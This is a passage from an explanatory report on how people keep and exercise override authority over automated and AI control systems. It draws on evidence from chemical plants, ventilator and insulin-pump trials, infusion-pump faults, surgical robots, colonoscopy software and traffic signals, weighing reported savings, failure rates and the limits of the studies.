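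The layers also protect less than they seem to if they share a sensor. Suppose a tank's level runs too high once a year, the operator misses one such alarm in ten, and the safety system fails once in 500 demands. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 5,000 years. But if the level runs high because the gauge has stuck, the alarm that depends on that gauge never sounds, and the tank overflows about once in 500 years.

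At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while a petrol tank was filling overnight. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold it in its working position. The petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring 43 people. The operators had about two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, but their only clue was a gauge reading that stayed constant while fuel flowed in.

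### How long an operator has after an alarm

Plant designers count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard only if she has enough time to act. By a common rule of thumb, she needs at least ten minutes and a clear action to take, and even then designers assume that she fails on one alarm in ten. The UK's nuclear regulator is more cautious and expects safety systems to deal with fast faults automatically, so that no human action is needed for about 30 minutes.

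These figures are planning assumptions, and a particular operator may need longer. The water plant operator needed 16 minutes. If the harm became irreversible 12 minutes after the alarm, she would act too late even though the ten-minute rule was met.

She also needs time to deal with other alarms. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation and more than one a minute as unacceptable. If each alarm takes four minutes to resolve, 15 an hour fill all her time. In 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. They had formal authority over the plant but did not have time to consider each alarm.

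Some companies now use AI to warn operators before the alarm sounds. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that a Honeywell system at a refinery TotalEnergies runs in Port Arthur, Texas, forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* gives a range of 5 to 10 minutes for a pilot phase that included both TotalEnergies and Chevron. Both figures come from the companies involved.

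Suppose harm follows ten minutes after an alarm and the operator needs 16 minutes to respond. A forecast 12 minutes before the alarm gives her 22 minutes, which is enough, but a forecast 5 minutes before it gives her only 15. The number of false forecasts also matters, because each one takes her time away from real alarms.

### A learned controller on a distillation column

In January 2022 the Japanese company JSR let a machine-learning controller operate two valves on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had set the valves by hand because conventional software could not handle the disturbances caused by changes in the weather. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the controller, reports that it ran for 35 days and that the product met its specifications.

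JSR and Yokogawa gave the controller authority in stages. It first learned by trial and error in a simulator, then proposed valve settings, which operators typed in themselves. The companies then connected it to the valves but kept the plant's existing emergency shutdown and interlocks, which block unsafe actions.

Operators were able to stop the controller, but some weren't sure they were allowed to. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop it. They were nervous because the controller was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. In an emergency, the call would have added to the time an override took.

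The team member says the fallback is to stop the AI and return to normal operation. Before the AI, normal operation for these valves meant a person adjusting them by hand. Yokogawa lists as a benefit that experienced operators no longer have to do this around the clock. But the longer the controller works well, the less practice they will have when they need to take over from it.

The 35-day test was also short. Even with no failures, its result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as one every 12 days. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, formally adopted the controller after almost a year of operation, according to Yokogawa (2023). A full year without failures would still be compatible with a rate as high as one every four months.

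Under IEC 61511, designers may not assume that an ordinary control system causes fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Demonstrating even that rate from operation alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. This is a strong reason to keep the separate shutdown system, however well the controller performs.

In a larger project announced in October 2025, several coordinated agents now directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The companies introduced the agents in three phases and again relied on the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa reports much less manual intervention but gives no count of interventions and no rule for handing control back.

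At other plants, a person still has to apply the AI's recommendations. The German company Evonik Oxeno uses AI models at Marl and Antwerp to recommend settings, which operators review before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reported in November 2026 that the company was developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. If Evonik does this without adding an approval step, operators will no longer be able to reject a setting before it takes effect.

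### Cooling systems that hand back to older software

Google made a similar change in its data centres earlier. From 2016 an AI system recommended cooling settings, and managers decided whether to use them. Two years later it began to control the cooling directly under operators' supervision, as Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, according to ITWeb, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and chose the best ones that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked those actions. Operators could end AI control at any time and return the site to its ordinary rules.

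In 2022, Luo and colleagues tested a controller with a more explicit fallback on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller set targets for the existing equipment and returned control to the building's usual program when the controller had no safe action available.

Handing control back to older software avoids the weakness of the fallback at the distillation column, because software does not get out of practice. But this works only where conventional software can do the job, and it could not control JSR's two valves. The handover also depends on the learned controller detecting that it has no safe action left, which a false sensor reading could prevent.

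*From Data to Valves* (November 2026) describes a newer controller for heating and cooling valves in buildings. It learns from each building's own data and acts within a built-in safety envelope. It also has a mathematical limit on how much any single corrupt reading can affect its forecasts. This limit protects better against brief errors than against a gauge that stays stuck, as the one at Buncefield did.

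The controller in *From Data to Valves* also learns every night, so its response to the same conditions may differ the next morning. Its training keeps it close to past behaviour, which should make sudden changes less likely. A building manager would still have to keep relearning where it goes wrong. Online workers in the 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues found this hard after a single update.

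The savings that companies report are easier to find than records of who overruled whom.

| System | Whose action changes the setting | Reported saving | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSR/ENEOS distillation column | The controller's | 40% less steam | Vendor and customer |
| Fadhili gas plant | The agents' | 10–15% less amine (a gas-cleaning chemical) and steam, about 5% less power | Vendor, with evaluation still under way |
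| Evonik distillation of 1-butene | The operator's | 6% less steam a day on average | Company researchers, in a journal |

The three savings are not comparable, because the plants and their earlier methods differ. Evonik's figure compares steam use before and after operators got the new display, so other changes at the plant may have contributed to the saving.

Google's best-known figure, a saving of around 40% in cooling energy, is for the version of its data-centre cooling AI that only made recommendations (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that the claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it. The same paper cites savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a learned controller in a working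 data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes learned control in large data centres as still at an early stage.

### Agents for abnormal situations, and official advice

Plant automation has usually done the routine work and left the exceptions to people. A product that Honeywell introduced in June 2026 would change that. Its AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Honeywell demonstrated the system as a proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, and the claimed gains in efficiency and reliability are so far only potential.

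Honeywell expects each operator to take on more responsibilities, and it expects less experienced operators to run plants with a veteran's knowledge. Both changes could weaken human authority when an agent is wrong. An operator with more equipment to watch takes longer to notice a problem, as the water plant operator did when she covered three plants. An inexperienced operator may have no independent basis for disagreeing with the agent.

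Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advise more caution. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends limiting AI's active control of this equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Large language models, which generate text and power many AI agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

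The agencies also want every process that uses AI to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger it. They advise owners to ensure that operators keep their manual skills and can check the AI against other sensors and their own senses. They also say contracts with vendors should specify when AI features can be switched off, and leave that decision to the operator.

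The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how much time a human "in the loop" needs to be effective. A company could follow it by adding an approval button without giving the operator time to consider each decision. A more practical recommendation may be to log AI decisions under identities separate from those of human users. A plant could then count how often people overruled the AI and check who was right. Vendors' announcements and aviation accident files both lack this information.

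### Robots beside people

Factories have traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences. If someone opens the gate, the robot makes a protective stop. Robots that share a space with people need other protections. The two main kinds limit either the force of a collision or the chance of one.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, sets force limits for each part of the body. A robot may press on a hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and may briefly strike it with twice that force. The accompanying pressure limits draw on a study in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt, so they are a weak guide to what is safe for children or frail patients.

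To prevent contact altogether, a robot can slow down or stop as a person approaches. The distance at which it must begin to stop is:

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + distance the robot travels meanwhile + allowance for measurement error

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot arm that is moving towards her at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a halt. Before the arm stops, she covers 0.64 metres and it covers 0.25, so the robot must start reacting when she is at least 0.89 metres away, plus the allowance. If a heavier load doubles the braking time, the 0.89 metres rises to 1.52. The time condition applies here too, but it is the machine that has to respond in time.

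Restarting a robot takes more authority than stopping it. After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not set the robot moving. Someone has to give a separate command, normally from outside the fenced area and with a clear view of anyone inside. A robot that stopped because someone came too close may resume by itself once that person has left, if its designers have provided a safe way to do so.

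A technician who programs a robot from inside the fence gets stronger authority. The robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while she holds a switch in its middle position. It stops if she lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. While she has control, nobody else may start the robot from another panel. This prevents the kind of conflict that occurred over Überlingen, where two aircraft followed different authorities.

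In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, for the first time since 2011. The revision added most of the 2016 specification to the standard and described the required safety functions in more detail. It also replaced the idea of a collaborative robot with that of a collaborative application, because an arm that is safe holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife. New cybersecurity requirements address the risk that an intruder changes a safety setting. Manufacturers can use such standards to help show that they comply with laws such as the EU Machinery Regulation. The standards record what engineers agreed on, but they do not show how many injuries they prevent.

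### How far the cockpit lessons apply

Control loops in a plant have modes, as autopilots do. In manual mode, the operator sets the valve. In automatic mode, she sets a target and the controller moves the valve. In cascade mode, another controller sets the target. An operator may have a hundred loops to watch. If she thinks one is in automatic when it is in manual, she may wait for a correction that the controller won't make.

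Still, public accident reports from plants seem to describe operators who were misled about the state of the equipment more often than clear cases of mode confusion. At Milford Haven, the screen showed a valve as open when it was shut. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, the same fault that simulator crews later faced. The light on the panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow, and part of the core melted. In that case, the operators had too much power to override a safety system that was responding correctly.

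The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described a case that comes closer to an automation surprise. Designers had programmed a reactor's computer to hold every setting and sound an alarm if it detected a fault. A sensor indicated low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added a catalyst and begun to increase the cooling, so the computer held the cooling at its low starting level. While the operators checked the gearbox, which had enough oil, the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Holding every setting was safe during most of the process, but not while the cooling needed to increase.

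Plant faults that develop slowly give operators more time to respond than pilots have, but the time helps only if operators know about the fault. Buncefield's operators had far more time than the Lion Air crew but didn't know anything was wrong. Being able to stop the plant is a more dependable advantage. But a shutdown can halt production for days, and restarting can be dangerous. The Bayer explosion happened during a restart. Operators therefore have reasons to hesitate even when nobody disputes their authority.

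Plants may also have to coordinate automation from several suppliers. Chemical Processing reports that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced plans in October 2026 for agents that would monitor control systems and optimise energy use. If one company's agent cut steam to save energy while another's raised it to protect a product, each could be obeying its own operator, and the plant would still need a rule for which command takes effect. Fadhili's agents avoid some of this difficulty because one supplier designed them to work together.

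Research offers little guidance on whether people or machines should decide when control passes between them in a plant. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies of systems whose level of automation changes during the work. Six studies were about cars, five about aerospace and one about ships, and two did not specify an industry. People generally preferred to control the changes themselves, but overall performance tended to be better when the machine controlled them.

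*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies and found moderate benefits from changing the level of automation during the work, with effect sizes of about 0.35 for task performance and 0.30 for measures related to safety. But these averages combine changes made by people with changes made by machines. The studies could also seldom measure accidents, so they relied on substitutes such as how well people recovered from failures. A plant that recorded its own handovers, including those that went well, could soon have better evidence on this question than the published experiments.

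## Hospitals and patients at home: evidence from clinical trials and device studies

An insulin pump or a ventilator can work much like the water plant's chlorine controller. A sensor takes a reading from the body, software calculates a dose or a breath, and a pump or valve delivers it. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), calls this physiologic closed-loop control. The person who can intervene may be a specialist beside the patient, a nurse in another room or the patient.

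| Device | What the sensor reads | What the software sets | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated ventilator | Oxygen in the blood, carbon dioxide in the breath | Size and rate of breaths, oxygen, pressure | Target ranges, and when to remove the breathing tube |
| Automated insulin pump | Glucose under the skin | Background insulin and some corrections | When to announce a meal, and how large it is |
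| Closed-loop anaesthesia | Electrical activity of the brain | Flow of the anaesthetic | How deeply the patient should sleep |

Patients differ from one another and change from hour to hour, whereas engineers can measure a holding tank once and rely on the figure for years. The FDA asks manufacturers to allow for both kinds of variation in patients, since a person may respond differently as an illness progresses, after a meal or when a doctor adds another drug. A controller that suits the average patient can therefore give the wrong dose even when every part works as designed.

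Medicine has an advantage over aviation as a source of evidence because doctors can randomly assign patients to manual or automated treatment when nobody knows which is better. Airlines could not run the same kind of trial by randomly assigning passengers to a pilot or an autopilot.

### Automated breathing against a good protocol

The largest such trial of ventilators is ACTiVE, published in *JAMA* as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of starting ventilation. Software adjusted the ventilator for 602 patients, and staff following a protocol adjusted it for the other 599. The main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and breathing without the machine, with patients who died scored as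 zero.

| Outcome | Automated | Protocol-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days (median) | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Days on the ventilator, among survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed a rescue treatment, such as turning face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and the others could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected automation to shorten time on the ventilator, according to their protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation*. NEJM Clinician notes that an earlier pooled analysis had found this benefit, but most of its studies were small or took place in units with variable practices. Perhaps automation helped in those units mainly by applying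 a consistent method, which the staff in ACTiVE already had.

*ACTiVE*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews critical-care trials, concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation. That seems slightly too strong. If 36.5% of patients die under the protocol, the trial's margin of error allows for a death rate of anywhere from about 32% to 43% under automation. The trial also left out patients with severe obesity, certain lung diseases or nerve and muscle disorders, who may be hardest for the software to treat. Researchers had to exclude another 313 patients after randomisation because nobody gave written consent, though the proportions excluded were similar in both groups.

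The software kept patients' breathing within better limits, at least in the 13% with enough data to judge, but this didn't measurably help patients survive or come off the ventilator sooner. Insulin and anaesthesia trials often report only how long a measurement stayed in its target range, so their results may also be weaker evidence about patients' health than they seem.

### Why these trials don't test the veto

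In ACTiVE, clinicians could override the software's preset targets at any time, and in both groups they decided when to remove the breathing tube. The trial therefore compared clinicians using the software with clinicians working without it. It supports the claim that clinicians using the software do about as well as skilled staff with a good protocol, but it can't show whether the power to override made the software safer.

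An invented example shows why. Suppose that among 1,000 patients on automated ventilation, 25 come to harm from a bad setting. There are many ways to reach that total, including these two:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the software alone would harm | 30 | 15 |
| Of those, patients whom clinicians save by overriding it | 20 | 5 |
| Patients harmed when clinicians replace a good setting | 15 | 15 |
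| Total harmed | 25 | 25 |

The override prevents five cases of harm in hospital A and causes ten extra cases in hospital B, but a trial comparing automated with manual treatment would get the same result in both hospitals. To detect the difference, researchers would need a third group in which nobody could override the software, and few ethics committees would allow that in intensive care.

Researchers could instead randomise how the override works, for example by requiring a second opinion before a non-urgent override. They could also study each override afterwards. The FDA recommends that devices log every mode change and the number of times clinicians intervene. In ACTiVE, the typical patient in the automated group spent 96% of ventilated hours in the assigned mode, according to The Bottom Line, so staff rarely abandoned the automation. We can't tell from this figure whether they were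 right when they did, or how often they changed a target without leaving the mode.

### Insulin pumps and the person who is asleep

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too little leads to dangerous chemical changes in the blood, and too much can make a person confused or unconscious. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin.

In 2019, Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial in which 112 people used an automated insulin pump and 56 used a glucose sensor with a pump that did not run as a closed loop. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Patients benefited most at night, when they were asleep and could not supervise the pump. This does not fit easily with the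 view that an inattentive human is the main danger. The controller's task is easiest at night because sleeping people don't eat or exercise.

Meals are harder to manage because food can raise glucose within minutes, while insulin under the skin takes about an hour or more to reach its full effect. A controller that waits for the sensor reacts too late. Users of most systems are therefore asked to announce a meal and estimate its carbohydrate. The user knows about the meal before the sensor can detect its effect, just as the traffic operator may know that a fire engine is about to leave its station.

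The information patients give a device can be rough. In a 2022 trial of a device called the bionic pancreas, users entered their weight and described each meal only as usual in size, larger or smaller. Over 13 weeks, their average blood sugar, as measured by a standard test, improved more than that of people who kept their usual treatment. But the usual treatment varied, and the trial did not compare rough meal descriptions with exact ones on the same device.

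Users who disagree with the controller have found that they can get more insulin by reporting carbohydrates they haven't eaten. If a pump gives one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, a user who wants three more units can report an extra 30 grams. Diabetes clinics call these "phantom" or "fake" carbs. Reporting them gives the user an override that the designers didn't intend, but it also puts a false meal in the record that her doctor will use to adjust the settings.

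Entering a meal accurately but late can be dangerous. Suppose a user forgets to announce a meal that needs six units of insulin. Her glucose climbs and the controller gives three extra units. If she then enters the whole meal and the pump doesn't subtract those three, she gets nine in total, even though she and the controller each responded sensibly to the meal. Neither can withdraw the insulin once it is in her body, but she can counteract it by eating sugar if she is awake and notices in time.

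Some people respond by giving up the automation. In 2020, Messer and colleagues reported that about 30% of 92 young users of an early automated pump had stopped using its automatic mode within six months. That pump frequently prompted users to do finger-prick tests and returned control to them when its conditions weren't met. Other patients and their families rewrote the rules themselves and published free software for running a pump. In a 2022 trial with 97 participants, those who used a version of this software spent 14 percentage points more time in range than those with a sensor and an ordinary pump. By writing and running their own software, patients and families took on the role of the absent engineer and much of the responsibility that usually comes with it.

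### Anaesthesia, and the machine nobody bought

In 2006, Liu and colleagues compared a closed-loop anaesthetic system with manual control in 164 surgical patients. A monitor used the brain's electrical activity to estimate how deeply each patient was asleep. Patients stayed in the target range 89% of the time with the closed loop and 70% with manual control. An anaesthetist was present throughout, so this trial didn't test the veto either.

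Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine was meant to reduce the need for an anesthesiologist. It gave the sedative propofol to healthy adults during examinations of the gut, and repeatedly prompted the patient, through an earpiece and a vibrating handset, to squeeze the handset. Only staff could decide to raise the dose, and the machine blocked them from doing so if the patient stopped responding. If her oxygen or breathing fell too far, it reduced or stopped the drug by itself.

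Sedation could therefore be increased only if both the person and the machine allowed it, while either could reduce it. Process plants use the same arrangement when they let either an operator or a safety system stop the process. This arrangement suits propofol because the drug wears off within minutes, so an unnecessary stop usually only wakes the patient too early.

In a trial of 1,000 patients, those given propofol by the Sedasys machine had smaller and shorter drops in oxygen than those who received standard sedation. But the standard group received different drugs, so the trial can't separate the machine's effect from propofol's. The FDA refused approval in 2010, then granted it in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it.

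Anaesthetists had opposed Sedasys, and many doctors and patients preferred deeper sedation than it could give. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether it was safe. It does show that a cautious division of authority can make a product less attractive, since Sedasys couldn't sedate deeply and the condition on its approval meant hospitals still needed the specialist.

### Infusion pumps that do something else

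The closest medical match to cockpit mode confusion comes from simpler machines, which give a drug at the rate a person enters. Woods and Sarter point to three studies from the 1990s that found the same patterns in medical equipment. Moll van Charante and colleagues (1993) studied doctors using automated drip controllers during heart surgery. Cook and Woods (1996) watched anaesthetists adapt to a new computerised monitor, partly by changing their routines to keep the screens they needed visible.

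Obradovich and Woods (1996) studied a pump that women at risk of premature birth used at home. It had several modes that were hard to tell apart, ambiguous alarms and little feedback about what it was doing. Nurses worked around these problems by devising their own ways to program the pump and teach patients. Pilots similarly avoid awkward modes near the ground, but the women at home had only the training the nurses gave them. In 1992, Cook, Woods and colleagues had described cases in which a pump delivered unintended doses of powerful heart drugs.

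These studies show how particular devices mislead people, but they can't show how often. Not every fatal error involves a mode. In 2006 a cancer patient in Edmonton, Canada, received four days' worth of chemotherapy in four hours. Her nurse had calculated the daily volume, 28.8 millilitres, but entered it as the hourly volume. A second nurse checked the figure and missed the error. By the time anyone noticed, the drug was in her body, and she died about three weeks later. The mistake resembles the one pilots can make when a single window accepts either a rate or an angle of descent.

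Many hospital infusion pumps now store a library of drugs with dose limits. Nurses can override a soft limit but not a hard one. On many models, though, they can avoid both by programming an infusion without naming the drug. If a hospital forbids this, nurses may be unable to give an unlisted drug in an emergency.

Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. Newer faults also involve phones and sensors:

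- In 2023 Insulet corrected an Android app for its insulin pump because the app ignored a decimal point typed before any other digit. A user who entered .5 units could therefore request 5.
- In 2024 Tandem recalled an iPhone app that kept restarting and drained the battery of the insulin pump it was connected to. The FDA had 224 reports of injury and none of death.
- In November 2025 Abbott warned that some glucose sensors could show false low readings. It had received 736 reports of serious harm and seven of deaths that might be connected.

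A false low reading would cause an automated pump to withhold insulin the patient needs, and a patient who checked the pump against the same sensor could be misled too. But Abbott's totals don't separate people with automated pumps from people who dosed by hand. Incident reports also omit errors that nobody noticed, and they don't record how many hours of normal use there were for each failure.

### Alarms, hidden decline and the danger of stopping

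Drew and colleagues (2014) counted alarms in five intensive care units for a month and found 187 audible alarms per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients hears an alarm about every four minutes, while British guidance for process operators treats one every ten minutes as acceptable. Of the more than 12,000 alarms for irregular heartbeats that the team examined, 89% were false. A nurse may miss a genuine warning because she has learned that most warnings are false.

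A controller that works well can also prevent an alarm that staff need to hear. The FDA warns that a device may hold a measurement steady by giving more and more treatment while the patient gets worse. For example, a patient who is bleeding internally may keep a normal blood pressure because a pump is increasing her medication. Without the pump, her falling pressure would set off an alarm. The FDA therefore wants the display to show how much treatment the device has given, and to warn staff when the device nears its limit without reaching the target.

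When two controllers treat the same patient, one can mask the other's error. Many anaesthetics lower blood pressure. If one controller gives too much anaesthetic, another can raise the pressure with a second drug, so the blood pressure looks normal while the patient receives too much of both. The FDA asks manufacturers to study such interactions between controllers likely to be used together. When a hospital connects machines from different suppliers, there may be no single company responsible for studying how they interact.

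Factories usually respond to a fault by stopping the process, but hospitals often can't. A patient who can't breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes if her ventilator stops. The FDA describes a fallback state in which a device that loses its sensor keeps giving the drug at a preset rate while it alerts the staff. That is better than stopping a drug that supports the heart, but the patient may soon need a different rate. The reactor Trevor Kletz described overheated because its computer held every setting when the cooling needed to increase.

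If a manufacturer's instructions rely on the user to recognise danger and intervene, the FDA asks in its guidance for test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. It also asks designers to consider the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training. Together, these recommendations come close to the time condition for a real override.

The guidance recommends that displays show the current mode and announce every change, partly to reduce mode confusion. It also suggests letting trainees experience complacency and loss of awareness during practice to learn how these happen. The guidance isn't binding and sets no minimum time for a user to respond. For controllers that use machine learning, its advice to manufacturers is mostly to describe how they trained and tested the software and to discuss their plans with the agency.

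### Surgical robots

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched FDA records from 2015 to 2023 and ranked the 49 robots they found on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions in one task | 4 |
| 3 | Plans a procedure for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
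| 4 | Performs whole procedures with little human intervention | 0 |
| 5 | Operates without human involvement | 0 |

In most "robotic surgery", a surgeon works through a machine. The Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate samples or harvest hair follicles. At Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the robot's proposed actions or plan and decides what it should carry out. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3.

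The counts depend on the scale used. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the laser follows a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set it up. An international technical report, described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, instead separates the questions of who generates, selects, carries out and monitors each option. This describes milling better, because the robot generates a plan, the surgeon accepts it and the robot cuts. But it doesn't specify what happens if the surgeon wants to stop halfway. A robot can safely pause with a bone half milled while she decides what to do, but a cut artery needs immediate attention, so a robot that operates on soft tissue needs a better fallback than stopping.

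Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested a robot with much more independence. It successfully performed part of a gallbladder removal on all eight organs tested, outside the body and without human help. According to The Robot Report, the work consisted of 17 tasks, such as placing clips and cutting between them, which the robot had learned from videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. One part of the software chose each step and wrote it as an instruction in words, and another turned the instruction into movements. The first part could also write corrections when a movement went wrong.

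The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. The organs also didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The written instructions may matter more for authority than the success rate, because a surgeon could in principle read an instruction and replace it before the robot moved. Kim and colleagues tested the robot working alone, so nobody knows yet whether a surgeon would have time to do this.

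### Do doctors lose skill when software helps them?

Overriding a system also requires a person who can still do the work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, while the doctor controls the instrument and decides what to remove.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They looked only at examinations done without it, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor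 detection skills, study finds*.

If the software caused the fall, that is surprising because these doctors never stopped doing the physical work. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, people who carried out the actions themselves recovered better when the machine failed. Here the software took over only part of the looking, and looking may be the skill that declined. A hospital that has people operate the equipment themselves might therefore still lose the judgement it wants from them.

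But the evidence for a causal effect is limited. Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have affected detection. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centres but by very different amounts, and that doctors found cancer slightly more often afterwards, in eight examinations compared with six before. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline continues or levels off. The review found no other study that directly measured how doctors' skill changed once the AI was absent, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also describes the evidence as scarce.

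Hospitals have to weigh a possible loss of skill against the benefit of using the software. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. If a hospital gained those 12.5 percentage points in every assisted examination and lost the 6 points seen in the Polish study in every unassisted one, it would still find more adenomas overall unless doctors worked without the software more than two-thirds of the time. If the gain were only 3 points, they would have to use the software in two-thirds of examinations to break even. Some recent studies of routine use suggest that the gain may be smaller than in the trials, so a hospital would need to measure both the gain and the loss among its own doctors, including in examinations without the software.

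## City traffic, power and water: evidence from outages and operating records

Nobody is in charge of a whole city in the way that a doctor is in charge of an intensive care patient treated by several machines. At a single junction, a controller in a roadside cabinet switches the lights, a traffic centre miles away can change their timing, and a police officer can wave drivers through a red light. The electricity depends on a grid operator that instructs generators owned by other companies. Some of the cars may belong to a fleet whose remote staff work in another country. Even with final authority over its own equipment, each party may be unable to get an ambulance through the junction.

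### From the detector to the green light

An adaptive traffic signal sets its green times based on the traffic detected by wire loops under the road or cameras above it. SCOOT, a British system from around 1980, typically changes a green by only a few seconds at a time, so an operator has several cycles to notice changes they disagree with.

The roadside controller carries out the new timing only if that timing meets the controller's own rules, such as a minimum green and a fixed amber. An operator in the traffic centre can usually choose a stored plan, hold a green or switch off the adaptive software, but can't shorten the amber or give green to two crossing streets. In US signal cabinets, a separate device monitors the current to the lamps. If conflicting greens stay lit for about half a second, it sets the whole junction flashing red. Like the safety system in a chemical plant, it works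 independently of routine control, and nobody in the traffic centre can overrule it.

A police officer at the junction has more authority than the traffic centre. She can open a panel in the signal cabinet and change the lights by hand. She can also ignore the lights and direct traffic herself, because drivers must obey her over the signal. She could even wave two crossing streams of traffic into each other, whereas the controller prevents the lights from doing this.

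Engineers have settled some other conflicts in advance by ranking the competing requests. At US traffic signals that accept requests for right of way, a train normally has precedence over a fire engine, and a fire engine over a bus. The fire engines in the hypothetical hill city would not have needed the operator's help if their station had been able to send the signal such a request.

Most published figures on the savings from smarter traffic signals come from the people who built them. Carnegie Mellon researchers reported that their Surtrac system cut travel times by about a quarter at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Google reports up to 30% fewer stops from its Green Light project, which uses AI to recommend timings that city engineers review before applying. Virginia's transport research council ran a more independent test of InSync, a commercial adaptive system, on 13 roads. Traffic on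 the main road generally moved faster, unless the road was already running well or was too full for any timing to help. Drivers on side streets often waited longer. Crashes fell by about 17%.

InSync optimises its timings rather than learning them by trial and error, so Virginia's results are only indirect evidence about learned controllers. The evaluation also compared new timings with old ones, so, like the ventilator trial, it can't show whether operators improved the results when they intervened.

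### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in the city, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, under the same approval arrangement as at the water plant, they also request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

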